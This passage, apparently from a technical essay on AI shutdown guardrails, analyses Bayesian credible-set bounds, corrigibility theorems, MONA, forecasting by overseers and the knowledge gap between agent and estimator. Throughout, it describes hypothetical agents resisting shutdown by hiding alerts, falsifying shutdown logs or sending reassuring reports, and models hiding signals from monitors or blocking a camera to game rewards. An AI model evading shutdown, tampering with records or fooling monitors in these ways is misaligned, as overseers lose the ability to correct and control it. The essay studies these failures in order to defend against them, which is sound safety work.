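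The limit can't be much improved. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of only 0.05, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and both make the same predictions afterwards. The true theory's posterior drops to roughly a twentieth of its prior and stays there, however many more observations the estimator makes.

One could use Proposition 4.2 directly. By Proposition 4.3, the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. But this divisor is so small that the bound is often above 1, which is useless for a probability.

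Bengio and colleagues get a better bound by defining a set of credible theories. The estimator ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it:

P(theory n | data) ≥ α × [P(theory 1 | data) + … + P(theory n | data)]

With α equal to 1, only the top theory qualifies. A smaller α lets in more theories, though always a finite number.

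Proposition 4.4 gives the condition for the set to contain the truth. If

α < δ × P(true theory)

where P(true theory) is the prior, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at all times. This follows from Proposition 4.2: the true theory's posterior stays above α, and the sum in the brackets can never be more than 1. Proposition 4.5 draws the conclusion that the true probability of harm is never above the highest one that any theory in the set gives.

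This guarantee holds for every action at every time with the same δ. The designers accept that risk once for the whole deployment, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with each step. Small influences can still add up, so an agent would also need a running budget.

### From harm to influence

Let S again be shutdown, a the proposed action and b the baseline. Each theory i has its own figure for the influence:

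influence of a under theory i = P(S | do(a), theory i) − P(S | do(b), theory i)

Proposition 4.4 doesn't mention harm. It says that the true theory is probably in the set, and if it is, then for any quantity calculated from a theory, the largest value in the set is at least the true value. Therefore, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|true influence of a| ≤ the largest |influence of a under theory i| for any credible theory i

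and the guardrail blocks a if the right-hand side is above the threshold ε. The result for independent data carries over too, because Bengio and colleagues prove a version of it for any bounded quantity that is never negative, and the absolute size of an influence is between 0 and 1. Designers who want a looser threshold for increases can take the largest rise and the largest fall separately.

The estimator has to calculate how much the action changes the chance of shutdown under each theory before it compares theories. Suppose that under one credible theory the chance is 0.30 whether or not the agent acts, while under another the action lowers it from 0.10 to 0.02. The highest chance under either theory is 0.30 with or without the action, so comparing only the highest chances would show no influence, even though the action lowers the chance by 0.08 under the second theory. Averaging can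 also hide influence. If the action raises the chance by 0.05 under one theory and lowers it by 0.05 under an equally probable one, the average change is zero, even though the action changes the chance under both.

### Three theories about the dashboard

Suppose the estimator has three theories about what would happen if the agent moved the alerts.

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted fall in the chance of shutdown | Largest α that lets it into the set |
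|---|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer reads the new dashboard | 0.70 | 0.002 | 1 |
| One reviewer reads it late | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| The strictest reviewer never opens it | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The average fall is

0.70 × 0.002 + 0.25 × 0.006 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.0069

so an estimator that averages would approve the move under a threshold of 0.01.

A cautious estimator with α at 0.1 would also approve the move. The third theory's posterior is only 0.05, below the 0.1 it needs to be in the set, so the largest fall is 0.006. If α is 0.04, the third theory is in the set, the largest fall is 0.08, and the guardrail blocks the move.

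The outcome therefore depends on α, and Proposition 4.4 gives the limit that α must stay below. If the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and the designers want to be 95% sure that it stays in the set (δ = 0.05), they need α below 0.005. With α at 0.04, the guardrail makes the right decision if the third theory is true, but δ would have to be above 0.4, so the guarantee behind that decision holds with a probability of less than 0.6. With α at 0.1, there is no guarantee. The weaker bound of Proposition 4.3 doesn't help either, because it only limits the influence to 0.8 (the largest product in the table, 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004, divided by 0.005).

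The drawback of a low α is that any theory with a posterior probability of 0.005 can block an action. If, under one such theory, shortening the paragraphs in an agent's reports lowers the probability that reviewers shut it down by 0.02, the agent can't shorten them.

### How small must α be?

Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, since nobody knows which theory is true. The set of credible theories comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used it for an AI that learns to imitate a person. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true model of that person, and accept that the designers will have to estimate this prior.

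One standard way to choose a prior is to write each theory as a computer program and halve its prior for every bit of length. A theory that takes 20 bits then has a prior of about one in a million, so with δ at 0.05, α must be below about 0.00000005. A realistic theory of how a group of reviewers behaves would take far more than 20 bits, so α would have to be far smaller still.

The number of theories to check can grow as α shrinks. If the most probable theory has a posterior of 0.70, the set can contain at most about 70 theories when α is 0.005, but up to about seven million when α is 0.00000005. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

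Cohen and colleagues have an attractive answer to excessive caution, which is to ask for help. For each possible action, their imitator takes the lowest probability that any credible model of the person gives it. Where the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as the probability of handing the decision to the person. In a toy example, it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the human adviser and an α of 0.00000000000001. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it consulted the adviser about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left.

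They also prove that the requests become rare over time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes using this imitator, rather than an ordinary Bayesian one, to restrain a more ambitious AI. It argues that a full Bayesian average never quite rules out strange possibilities, and an AI that is optimising hard can exploit them.

An influence guardrail could likewise refer an action to the overseers when its influence is above the threshold under some credible theories and below it under others. For the dashboard, somebody could ask the strictest reviewer whether she would open it. The proof that requests become rare wouldn't automatically apply, though, because it relies on each answer showing directly how the person behaves. An overseer who approves an action may not know how it will affect her own decision next month.

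### When the data can't settle the causes

The true theory has to be right about interventions as well as the records. Take the AI that makes extra backups in weeks when something has gone wrong. In one theory, the faults lead to shutdowns and the backups make no difference. In another, the overseers shut the AI down because they dislike the backups, and the faults make no difference. Both theories can predict the same records as long as the AI keeps making extra backups in exactly the weeks with faults, but they differ on what would happen if somebody made it stop making them.

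Proposition 3.1 requires every theory to make different predictions about the observations, so it doesn't cover two theories that make the same predictions. Propositions 4.2 to 4.5 allow such theories. The ratio of the two theories' posteriors always equals the ratio of their priors. If the set contains both, the guardrail uses the more worrying one, so the bound remains valid, but more data of the same kind will never make the guardrail less cautious.

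If the estimator's list contains only a theory that predicts the records correctly but is wrong about the causes, the bound can fail without the data revealing it. The requirement of a positive prior is therefore stronger than it looks. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives lower and upper bounds for a related quantity, the causal harm of an AI's decision compared with a baseline decision.

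An experiment could distinguish between the theories. The designers could toss a coin each week to decide whether the agent makes backups, which seems harmless. But doing the same for whether it hides alerts from the strictest reviewer would interfere with the decision they are trying to protect. A rehearsal with invented faults might be a reasonable substitute, provided reviewers treat it like a real review.

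### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of 10 arms and receives a reward. Each arm has 10 visible yes-or-no features. A hidden list of 10 yes-or-no values determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward.

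The bandit explodes, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeds a limit. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail, each of which rejected an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold:

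- one that averaged over the posterior
- one that used the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm, as in Proposition 3.3
- one that used the most worrying theory in the credible set, as in Proposition 4.5, with various values of α
- one that "cheated" by using the true theory.

Over 10,000 episodes, the results for the credible set depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few arms and the agent often died. Allowing more arms increased the agent's reward up to a point, but with a threshold of 0.1, early deaths began to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as cautious, although the data weren't independent and its guarantee didn't apply.

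Intermediate values of α gave results similar to averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The averaging guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds but many at higher ones, where it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail. The experiment therefore shows that a designer can get safety by setting α low, at a large loss of usefulness, but not that a cautious estimator gives a better trade-off between the two than an average does.

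Even the cheating guardrail, which uses the true risk of each action, had many deaths with a threshold of 0.1, because the risk adds up over many steps. If every step carries a 0.1 chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 steps is 0.93.

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues let an agent choose arms at random and checked how often the highest estimate in the credible set was at least the true risk. When α was large, this happened more often than the theory guarantees. But when they looked only at arms with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. An audit of influence estimates could mislead in the same way, since most of an agent's actions hardly affect shutdown and their influence is easy to estimate. The audit should report accuracy for high-influence actions separately.

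The game was also much easier than forecasting shutdown. The true theory was certain to be among the 1,024 and had a known prior of 1/1,024, so a designer who wanted a 95% guarantee could calculate that α must be below about 0.00005. The computer could also work out every posterior exactly.

For realistic problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posteriors and find the cautious theories. They list several open problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to use partial theories when complete ones are too large, and how to correct for the network's errors, which the acting agent might learn to exploit. One co-author introduced the work in a forum post, also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* He agrees there that obtaining the Bayesian estimator is the hard part and that it probably requires a solution to eliciting latent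 knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about things its trainers can't observe. He describes the goal as a safety case that involves proofs, not a formal proof of safety.

### "It stopped" and "the log says it stopped"

The estimator learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which the data show whether harm occurred, and a rival theory in which they show whether somebody *recorded* harm. While the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so even unlimited accurate records can't favour the right one.

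If the recording fails, the situation gets worse, because the data then match the theory about records and contradict the theory about real harm. The posterior probability of the theory about real harm therefore falls, perhaps sharply.

The same problem arises with shutdown. Suppose the agent that runs a company's servers proposes to take over the program that writes the shutdown log. One theory is about whether the agent really stops. It predicts that the takeover would lower the chance of a real shutdown from 0.10 to 0.02, because the agent could keep running after some shutdown orders while the log records that it has stopped. The other theory is about what the log records, and it predicts no change. If both theories are in the credible set, the largest influence is 0.08 and the guardrail blocks the takeover.

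Now suppose the guardrail had let it through. The agent ignores an order, and the log records that it stopped. If each false entry is five times as likely under the theory about the log as under the theory about real shutdowns, and both started with posteriors of 0.5, then after four false entries the theory about real shutdowns has a posterior of 0.0016. With α at 0.005, it drops out of the set. The estimator now considers only what the log records, so its worst-case estimate for further tampering is zero.

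The guarantee is therefore strongest before the recording has ever failed. Bengio and colleagues show that the set contains both theories for as long as the recording has never failed, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0. A guardrail could then prevent the first act of tampering, if the true theory counts tampering as harm, or in this case as influence over shutdown, and classifies the proposed action as tampering. That classification may be difficult if the takeover looks like routine maintenance.

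The same problem affects records of the overseers' decisions. A ticket marked "continue" may mean that the overseers decided to let the agent run, or that the agent marked the ticket. Separate evidence, such as a power meter the agent can't reach or a phone call to the reviewers, would make a false entry more likely to be noticed, though if the agent gained access to both the log and the meter, it could falsify both.

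In their 2026 paper on the disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues build the distinction into the training data. They want to store most sources as claims, with details such as who made the claim and when, and to keep plain statements of fact for direct measurements, proofs, completed computations and hypotheses. The log entry would become "the log reported a shutdown at 14:00", and the predictor would assign a separate probability to whether the agent actually stopped. This should keep the predictor from treating a false entry as a fact, but it would still need other evidence to work out whether the agent stopped. The paper specifies what the conversion must achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

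### A guarantee that requires accurate estimates

An estimator that uses a credible set can be unsure how the world works, as long as it gives the true hypothesis enough probability to include it in the set. The guarantee in Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead depends on accurate estimates.

In Nayebi's model, an AI assistant can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Its five objectives are to wait for approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid side effects and do its task. The weights on these objectives are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh safety. The off-switch objective is close to a limit on shutdown influence, because it penalises any rise or fall in the probability that the switch works, compared with doing nothing. It covers whether the assistant stops when ordered to, but not whether the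 overseers give the order.

If the assistant maximises the correct weighted total, it always waits, never lies and never has avoidable side effects. For a learned approximation in a single round, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × estimation error)

where a failure is any breach of those three rules, and C is a number that gets smaller as the gaps between the weights grow.

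The theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumes that the learned total is within the estimation error of the true total on *every* possible history, including ones that almost never happen. The proof in the extended version relies on this because it compares the assistant's policy with other policies that may lead to quite different histories. According to the abstract, however, the result holds if the assistant learns each objective to a small mean-squared error, which is an average over some set of situations, such as the histories in the training data, weighted by how often each occurs.

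The difference between average error and largest error matters for shutdown. Suppose an estimate of whether the switch still works is perfect in 999 of 1,000 equally common histories and wrong by 1 in the last, where the agent has quietly disabled the switch. The mean-squared error is only 0.001, but the largest error is 1. A low average error in testing therefore doesn't establish the bound on the largest error that the theorem needs.

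The required accuracy is also high. If the five objectives have weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1, the task reward is between −1 and 1, and the smallest possible penalty for side effects is 0.5, then C is about 0.4. To keep the chance of failure below 0.05 with perfect planning, the learned total must be within about 0.03 of the true total on every history, on a scale from −101 to 61.

Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds, but under conditions that hardly any useful agent would meet. The extension uses a discount factor, γ, which is how much the assistant values a reward in the next round compared with the same reward now. The safety margin for each objective must exceed the largest effect that later rounds could have. The extended version says that this requires extra measures, such as capping rewards, when γ is 1/2 or more, but the condition already fails at lower values. The margin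 for side effects is always smaller than the weight on that objective, which is less than a quarter of the sum of the weights on the four safety objectives. The theorem's condition therefore requires γ to be below 1/9.

Such an agent would care very little about its future, so it would have little reason to resist shutdown. The bound also weakens quickly with each round. With γ at 0.1, the formula for five rounds multiplies the error by 11,111, so a guarantee over five rounds would need estimates thousands of times more accurate than a guarantee over one would.

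The probabilities in the switch objective come from the assistant's own beliefs about the world. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate what would happen if the assistant did nothing, so that part of the measurement would no longer come from the assistant. The theorem would still require the resulting total to be accurate on every history, including those where the assistant has seen something that the monitors haven't.

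## Can the overseers' own forecasts serve as the measure?

Every estimator so far is meant to predict from outside what the overseers will decide. The overseers could instead forecast their own decision, once for the proposed action and once for the baseline, and the guardrail could apply the same threshold to their answers.

### What overseers know about themselves

Overseers can often describe decisions they have never had to make. If they have never shut an agent down, a model has no examples of shutdowns to learn from, but they can still say they would shut the agent down if it deleted a customer's data. They also know their own habits, such as which dashboards they never open.

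The wording of the question matters. Suppose any one of three reviewers can order a shutdown, and each decides independently. The strictest does so with a probability of 0.08 and the other two with a probability of 0.011 each, so the chance of a shutdown is

1 − 0.92 × 0.989 × 0.989 ≈ 0.10

If the alerts move to the new dashboard, the strictest reviewer's figure drops to 0 and the group's to 0.02. A guardrail that combines the reviewers' answers about their own decisions therefore detects the full influence of −0.08. If it instead uses the median of their forecasts of the group's decision, the result is 0.098, because the other two reviewers don't know the strictest reviewer's habits, and the guardrail allows the move.

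Overseers can also make their decision easier to forecast by fixing rules in advance. They might commit to shutting the agent down after a second outage in a month, or after any unexplained gap in the logs. They then have to forecast outages and gaps rather than how they will feel. Such rules also help separate good work from interference, which the influence figure can't do alone. An agent that prevents an outage is doing its job, but one that hides an outage is defeating the rule. No list of rules covers every problem, so overseers will want to keep some discretion, and their forecasts have to account for how they will use it.

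### Approving actions instead of forecasting shutdowns

Many people would find it easier to judge whether an action seems sensible than to estimate the probability of their own future decision. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that uses the first kind of judgement to address reward hacking, where an AI earns a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. The paper isn't specifically about shutdown, so applying it here is an inference.

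Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total reward, including rewards that come much later. The agent can therefore learn to spend its early steps corrupting whatever will measure its later ones. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on what it earns at once, and lets the overseers supply the foresight:

ordinary training: maximise reward now + expected later rewards

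MONA: maximise reward now + overseers' approval now

In MONA, the approval is the overseers' estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with the MONA objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards. If such an agent ran a company's servers, training would give it no reason to hide an alert today to gain reward after the next review, unless hiding the alert looked good to the overseers.

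In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its code scored well on those tests but badly on a better set that the model never saw. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.

Another experiment is closer to the problem of misleading overseers. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected them from the summary alone. The experimenters rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances as comfortable and an English applicant's identical finances as precarious. A monitor looking for mentions of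 nationality found almost nothing. When they changed only the nationality on an application, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data released with the original code. An ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

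Real overseers aren't perfect, so Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the result to too little optimisation, since these agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to cheat either.

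Approval has to depend on what the overseers expect, not on what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based each loan summary's approval on the decision a frozen model then made from it, the hidden signals came back. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem: traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval, without telling anyone that the reward was undeserved.

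Observant traders would be an advantage if their forecasts were used to limit influence. If they noticed that moving the alerts would make a shutdown less likely, they would report a larger influence, and the guardrail would block the move. Influence forecasts also need to be checked against real decisions, so the safest arrangement is probably to use past reviews to score the forecasters and never to reward the agent for how a review turns out.

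MONA doesn't help if the agent can do the damage in a single step, such as by sending one persuasive message. It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseers wouldn't understand, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players.

### What the overseers must be able to see

The overseers' forecasts are only useful if their decisions are sound. *Human Control* contains a definition of what that requires, called shutdown instructability. Carey and Everitt draw the situation as a chain of causes:

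D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. D₁ is how it steers the conversation, and H is the person's instruction to stop or carry on. D₂ is whether the chatbot obeys or opens a new chat window, S is whether it and any helpers it has created really shut down, and U is how good the result is for the person. The chatbot can interfere at D₁, before the instruction, or at D₂, after it.

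An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if someone makes the person ask for shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the agent's conduct ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they have seen, letting the agent continue is worse on average than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

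Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions does the person no harm on average.

Vigilance requires something of the person as well as the agent. Someone who sees nothing can still be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, and better information lets them ask less often. Suppose the AI that runs the servers is worth 1 in a good month and −5 in a month with a serious fault, one month in five has such a fault, and a shutdown is worth 0. Overseers who see the alerts need to stop the AI only in the bad months. If the AI hides the alerts, running it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than a shutdown, so vigilant overseers must stop it every month.

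Now suppose a fault does only 2 units of harm. The average with the alerts hidden is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so vigilant overseers may let the AI run every month. If they could see the alerts, they would stop it in the bad months and the average would be 0.8. Hiding the alerts cuts the chance of shutdown from 0.2 to 0 and halves the AI's value, yet the AI can still meet all three conditions. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information. That seems too strong for withheld information. A limit on influence would catch this case if the estimator knew what the alerts would have shown.

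They acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation remain possible. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, since the person would still be better off on balance. It could even manipulate people into being vigilant.

In its favour, the definition lets an agent lower its chance of shutdown by doing good work, which a crude limit on influence forbids. But checking it requires knowing how good each outcome is for the person, and if designers knew that, they could build an agent to pursue good outcomes directly. Measuring influence requires only a forecast of what the overseers will do. The definition also requires vigilance to hold with probability 1, which no real group of reviewers will manage.

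### Correcting for what the overseers believe

Overseers react to what they think the agent did. In an early experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw. If the designers know that she thought she saw a grasp, they can infer that she approves of grasping and reward real grasps.

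In their model, an evaluator's score depends on features of the behaviour:

score given = sum of (strength she believes the feature has × how much she values it)

score deserved = sum of (strength the feature really has × how much she values it)

Designers want to know the score a program deserves under the evaluator's values, but they see only the score she gave. Suppose she values working code at 2 points and a security hole at −5. If she misses the hole in a working program, she gives it 2. If she never notices a hole in any program, designers can't learn from her scores how she feels about holes, and an AI trained on values inferred from those scores might treat holes as desirable. But if she spots the hole in another working program and gives it −3, designers can infer the −5 from the difference between the two scores. They can then correct the first score to −3, provided they know that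 she missed the hole there.

Lang and Forré prove that this works in general when the features people believe they saw can be combined to reproduce every mix of features that can really occur. Designers can use a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs instead of an exact one, as long as it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity about the deserved scores. Lang and Forré suggest building the broader model from a large pretrained AI model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested the proposal on people.

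The same correction could apply to forecasts of shutdown, though this goes beyond the paper. If the overseers forecast 0.098 because they think everyone reads the new dashboard, the guardrail could instead use their forecast of what they would do if one reviewer never saw the alerts. The overseers would then supply only their reactions, and another person or model would have to supply the facts. That source would need information about both what the overseers believe and what is true, and may be no better informed about the truth than they are.

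### When the agent changes the forecaster

MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the agent still gains by making the approver think an action will turn out well. Forecasts have the same weakness, and it can be harder to see. Suppose the agent sends the overseers a misleadingly reassuring report that lowers the chance that they will shut it down from 0.10 to 0.04. If the guardrail collects their forecasts after they have read the report, they will put the chance of shutdown at 0.04 whether or not the agent takes its next action. The measurement misses the report's influence because the baseline already includes it.

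To detect a report's influence on the overseers, somebody must forecast its effect before they read it. A second group could read it first and predict how their colleagues will react, although the report may persuade that group too. When the deployment begins, the overseers could also write down how likely they would be to order a shutdown in various situations, then answer the same questions every month. If they become much more lenient about unexplained gaps in the logs, that is a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove manipulation, because the agent may have earned their trust.

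### When the forecast changes the decision

A separate model can keep its forecasts sealed until a review is over. Overseers can't seal their own forecasts from themselves. Suppose a high forecast prompts them to help the agent fix its faults, so that the chance of shutdown after they announce a forecast q is

f(q) = 0.3 − 0.5q

for any q up to 0.6, and 0 above that. If they announce 0.3, the true chance becomes 0.15. If they announce 0.15, it becomes 0.225. A forecast is right after the announcement only if it satisfies the fixed-point condition

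q = f(q)

which here gives q = 0.3 − 0.5q, and therefore q = 0.2. Overseers who kept revising would get there: 0.3, 0.15, 0.225, 0.1875 and so on.

The feedback also affects the measured influence. If an action lowers the 0.3 in the formula to 0.27, the consistent forecast falls from 0.2 to 0.18, so the measured influence is −0.02. It would have been −0.03 if the overseers had heard the same forecast in both cases.

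*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains that a consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous, and that there is only one if the chance always moves by less than some fixed fraction of the change in the forecast. Otherwise, there can be several. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after reading the prediction. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each match the resulting chance of a run.

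Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the decision it leads to. Suppose the overseers distrust reassurance and shut the agent down exactly when the forecast probability of shutdown is below 0.5. Any forecast below 0.5 then makes shutdown certain, so it should have been 1, and any other forecast rules shutdown out, so it should have been 0.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the search for a consistent forecast to the scaffold, so the predictor only has to estimate how likely the event is if the system announces a given forecast q. If the scaffold finds several consistent forecasts, it may choose the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If it finds none, it can choose the q with the smallest gap between forecast and result, or announce nothing.

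For the distrustful overseers, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at least 0.5, which occurs when the forecast is 0.5 and the true chance is 0. Announcing no forecast is clearly better. When several forecasts are consistent, choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 practically decides whether the agent keeps running, so the overseers should themselves write the rule for choosing.

### Forecasters who gain by steering

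Paying forecasters for accuracy can make matters worse. The quadratic rule is a standard way of scoring forecasts, and it rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome. With the formula above, however, the forecast that scores best under this rule is 0.275, not 0.2. The true chance of shutdown is then only about 0.16, so the reward for accuracy has made the overseers less likely to shut the agent down. The forecaster gains by exaggerating because a higher forecast makes shutdown rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a consistent one, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no events such as shutdown, they show how to design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a consistent one as desired, if the forecast's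 effect on the event is limited.

One could instead ask for a separate forecast for each possible guardrail response, so that the forecasts already allow for it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that this creates a new incentive, because the forecaster can now influence which option gets chosen. This is a serious problem for measuring shutdown influence. Suppose moving the alerts lowers the chance of shutdown from 0.10 to 0.02. A forecaster who reports this gets the move blocked and is then scored on the 0.10 case, which is less predictable, for an expected score of about −0.33 under the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster honestly gives 0.02 for the move but falsely gives 0.025 for the baseline, the move passes, the expected score rises to −0.10, and nobody discovers the false figure because the baseline never happens.

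Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each one against the others. Steering towards a predictable option then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by it. Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true chances, a person who uses the forecasts to choose between options will choose the one they really prefer. The proof doesn't directly cover a guardrail that compares two chances of shutdown, and the scoring gives only a weak incentive to be honest about options that nobody takes. Occasionally blocking a harmless action at random would test some of the baseline forecasts. A panel of overseers could compete in the same way, but this wouldn't expose a mistake they all share.

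### Whom to ask

Overseers' forecasts are likely to be more accurate than a model's when the decision depends on the overseers' own standards and they can see what the agent is doing. If the agent asks to skip a weekly report, for example, the overseers can predict their own reaction better than any model can, especially when there are few past shutdowns to learn from.

A model is likely to forecast better than the overseers when the decision depends on many small facts, such as which alerts arrive late and who is on holiday. It can also check thousands of actions a day, which no panel could, and forecast how people will react to a message without showing it to them. People may also misjudge themselves. For example, a reviewer may sincerely say that she reads every alert when she hasn't opened one in months, and a model with access to the records could correct the error.

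The overseers could set the shutdown rules and say how they would react to described situations, while a model estimates how likely each situation is. But if only the agent knows that a fault has occurred, nobody will ask the overseers about it, and the model will have no evidence for giving it a high probability.

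## What goes wrong when the agent knows more than the estimator?

An outside estimator can use only what it has seen, and the acting agent has often seen more. The difference between what the two know is the knowledge gap. The agent also chooses which actions to propose, and its choice can depend on exactly what the estimator doesn't know. This makes the gap more damaging than if it only made the estimates less precise.

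### Where the gap comes from

The simplest source of the knowledge gap is a fact that the agent has observed and the estimator hasn't. The AI that runs a company's servers can see who opens which page, so it knows that the strictest reviewer never opens the new dashboard. The overseers can close this part of the gap by giving the estimator the same access logs.

An estimator that has the same logs as the agent may still fail to work out what the agent has learned from them. Suppose the reviewers share one account, so finding the strictest reviewer's habits in the logs requires comparing the times of the visits with the staff's working hours. The agent works with these logs all day and has made the comparison, while the estimator spent only a few seconds on them. More computing time or a more capable estimator might help here, but more records won't.

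The gap is harder to close when the estimator lacks the agent's concepts. Over thousands of reviews, an agent may have learned how layout, timing and wording together lead reviewers to treat a fault as routine. If the estimator describes a dashboard only by who opens it and how often, none of its theories covers that pattern. A cautious Bayesian bound doesn't help, because it holds only if the true theory is among those the estimator considers. The agent may also be unable to describe the pattern, since training can teach a model a skill without teaching it to explain that skill.

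### Right on average, wrong about this case

An estimator with such a gap can be perfectly honest and well calibrated. Suppose 40 teams moved their alerts to a new dashboard. In 39 teams, every reviewer kept reading the alerts and the chance of shutdown stayed at 0.10. In the other team, the strictest reviewer stopped seeing them and the chance fell to 0.02. The average chance after the move is

(39 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02) / 40 = 0.098

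which is the estimator's figure from the original example. An audit of all 40 moves would find nothing wrong with it, although it is slightly off for 39 teams and badly off for one. An agent that knows its own team is the exception knows that the influence is −0.08. The estimator reports −0.002, and the guardrail approves the move.

This might be tolerable if agents proposed the move for reasons unrelated to the reviewers, because the guardrail would let through one bad move in 40 and the average influence would stay well below the threshold of 0.01. It is not tolerable if agents propose the move mainly in cases where it has an influence.

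### What changes when the agent chooses

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 actions that all look alike to the estimator. Fifty of them would remove the 0.10 chance of shutdown entirely, and the other 950 wouldn't affect it. If we count a fall in the chance as a positive number, the estimator's figure for each action is

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.005

This is half the threshold, so the guardrail would pass any of the 1,000. If the agent picked at random, the figure would be correct on average.

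Now suppose the agent prefers to keep running and can tell the actions apart. It picks one of the 50, and the true influence is 0.10, twenty times the estimate. The estimator was calibrated across all 1,000 actions, but that doesn't make it calibrated on the subset the agent chooses from.

This error arises only when the agent knows more than the estimator and its choices depend on the actions' influence over shutdown. If the agent couldn't tell the actions apart either, it would have to pick at random, and 0.005 would be right again. Training could make the agent's choices depend on that influence even if the agent never consciously wishes to stay on or reasons about shutdown. An agent that keeps running finishes more tasks, so training that rewards finished tasks could favour the 50 actions.

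An audit would take a long time to reveal the estimator's error. The estimated chance of shutdown after the action is 0.095, but the real chance is zero. Even if the estimate were right, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no shutdown in 20 reviews. That chance falls below 5% only after 31 reviews, which would take more than two and a half years at one review a month.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

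Decision analysts know a related effect. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if no estimate is biased, because the highest estimate is probably high partly due to random error. The reference page *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options each have a true value of zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85.

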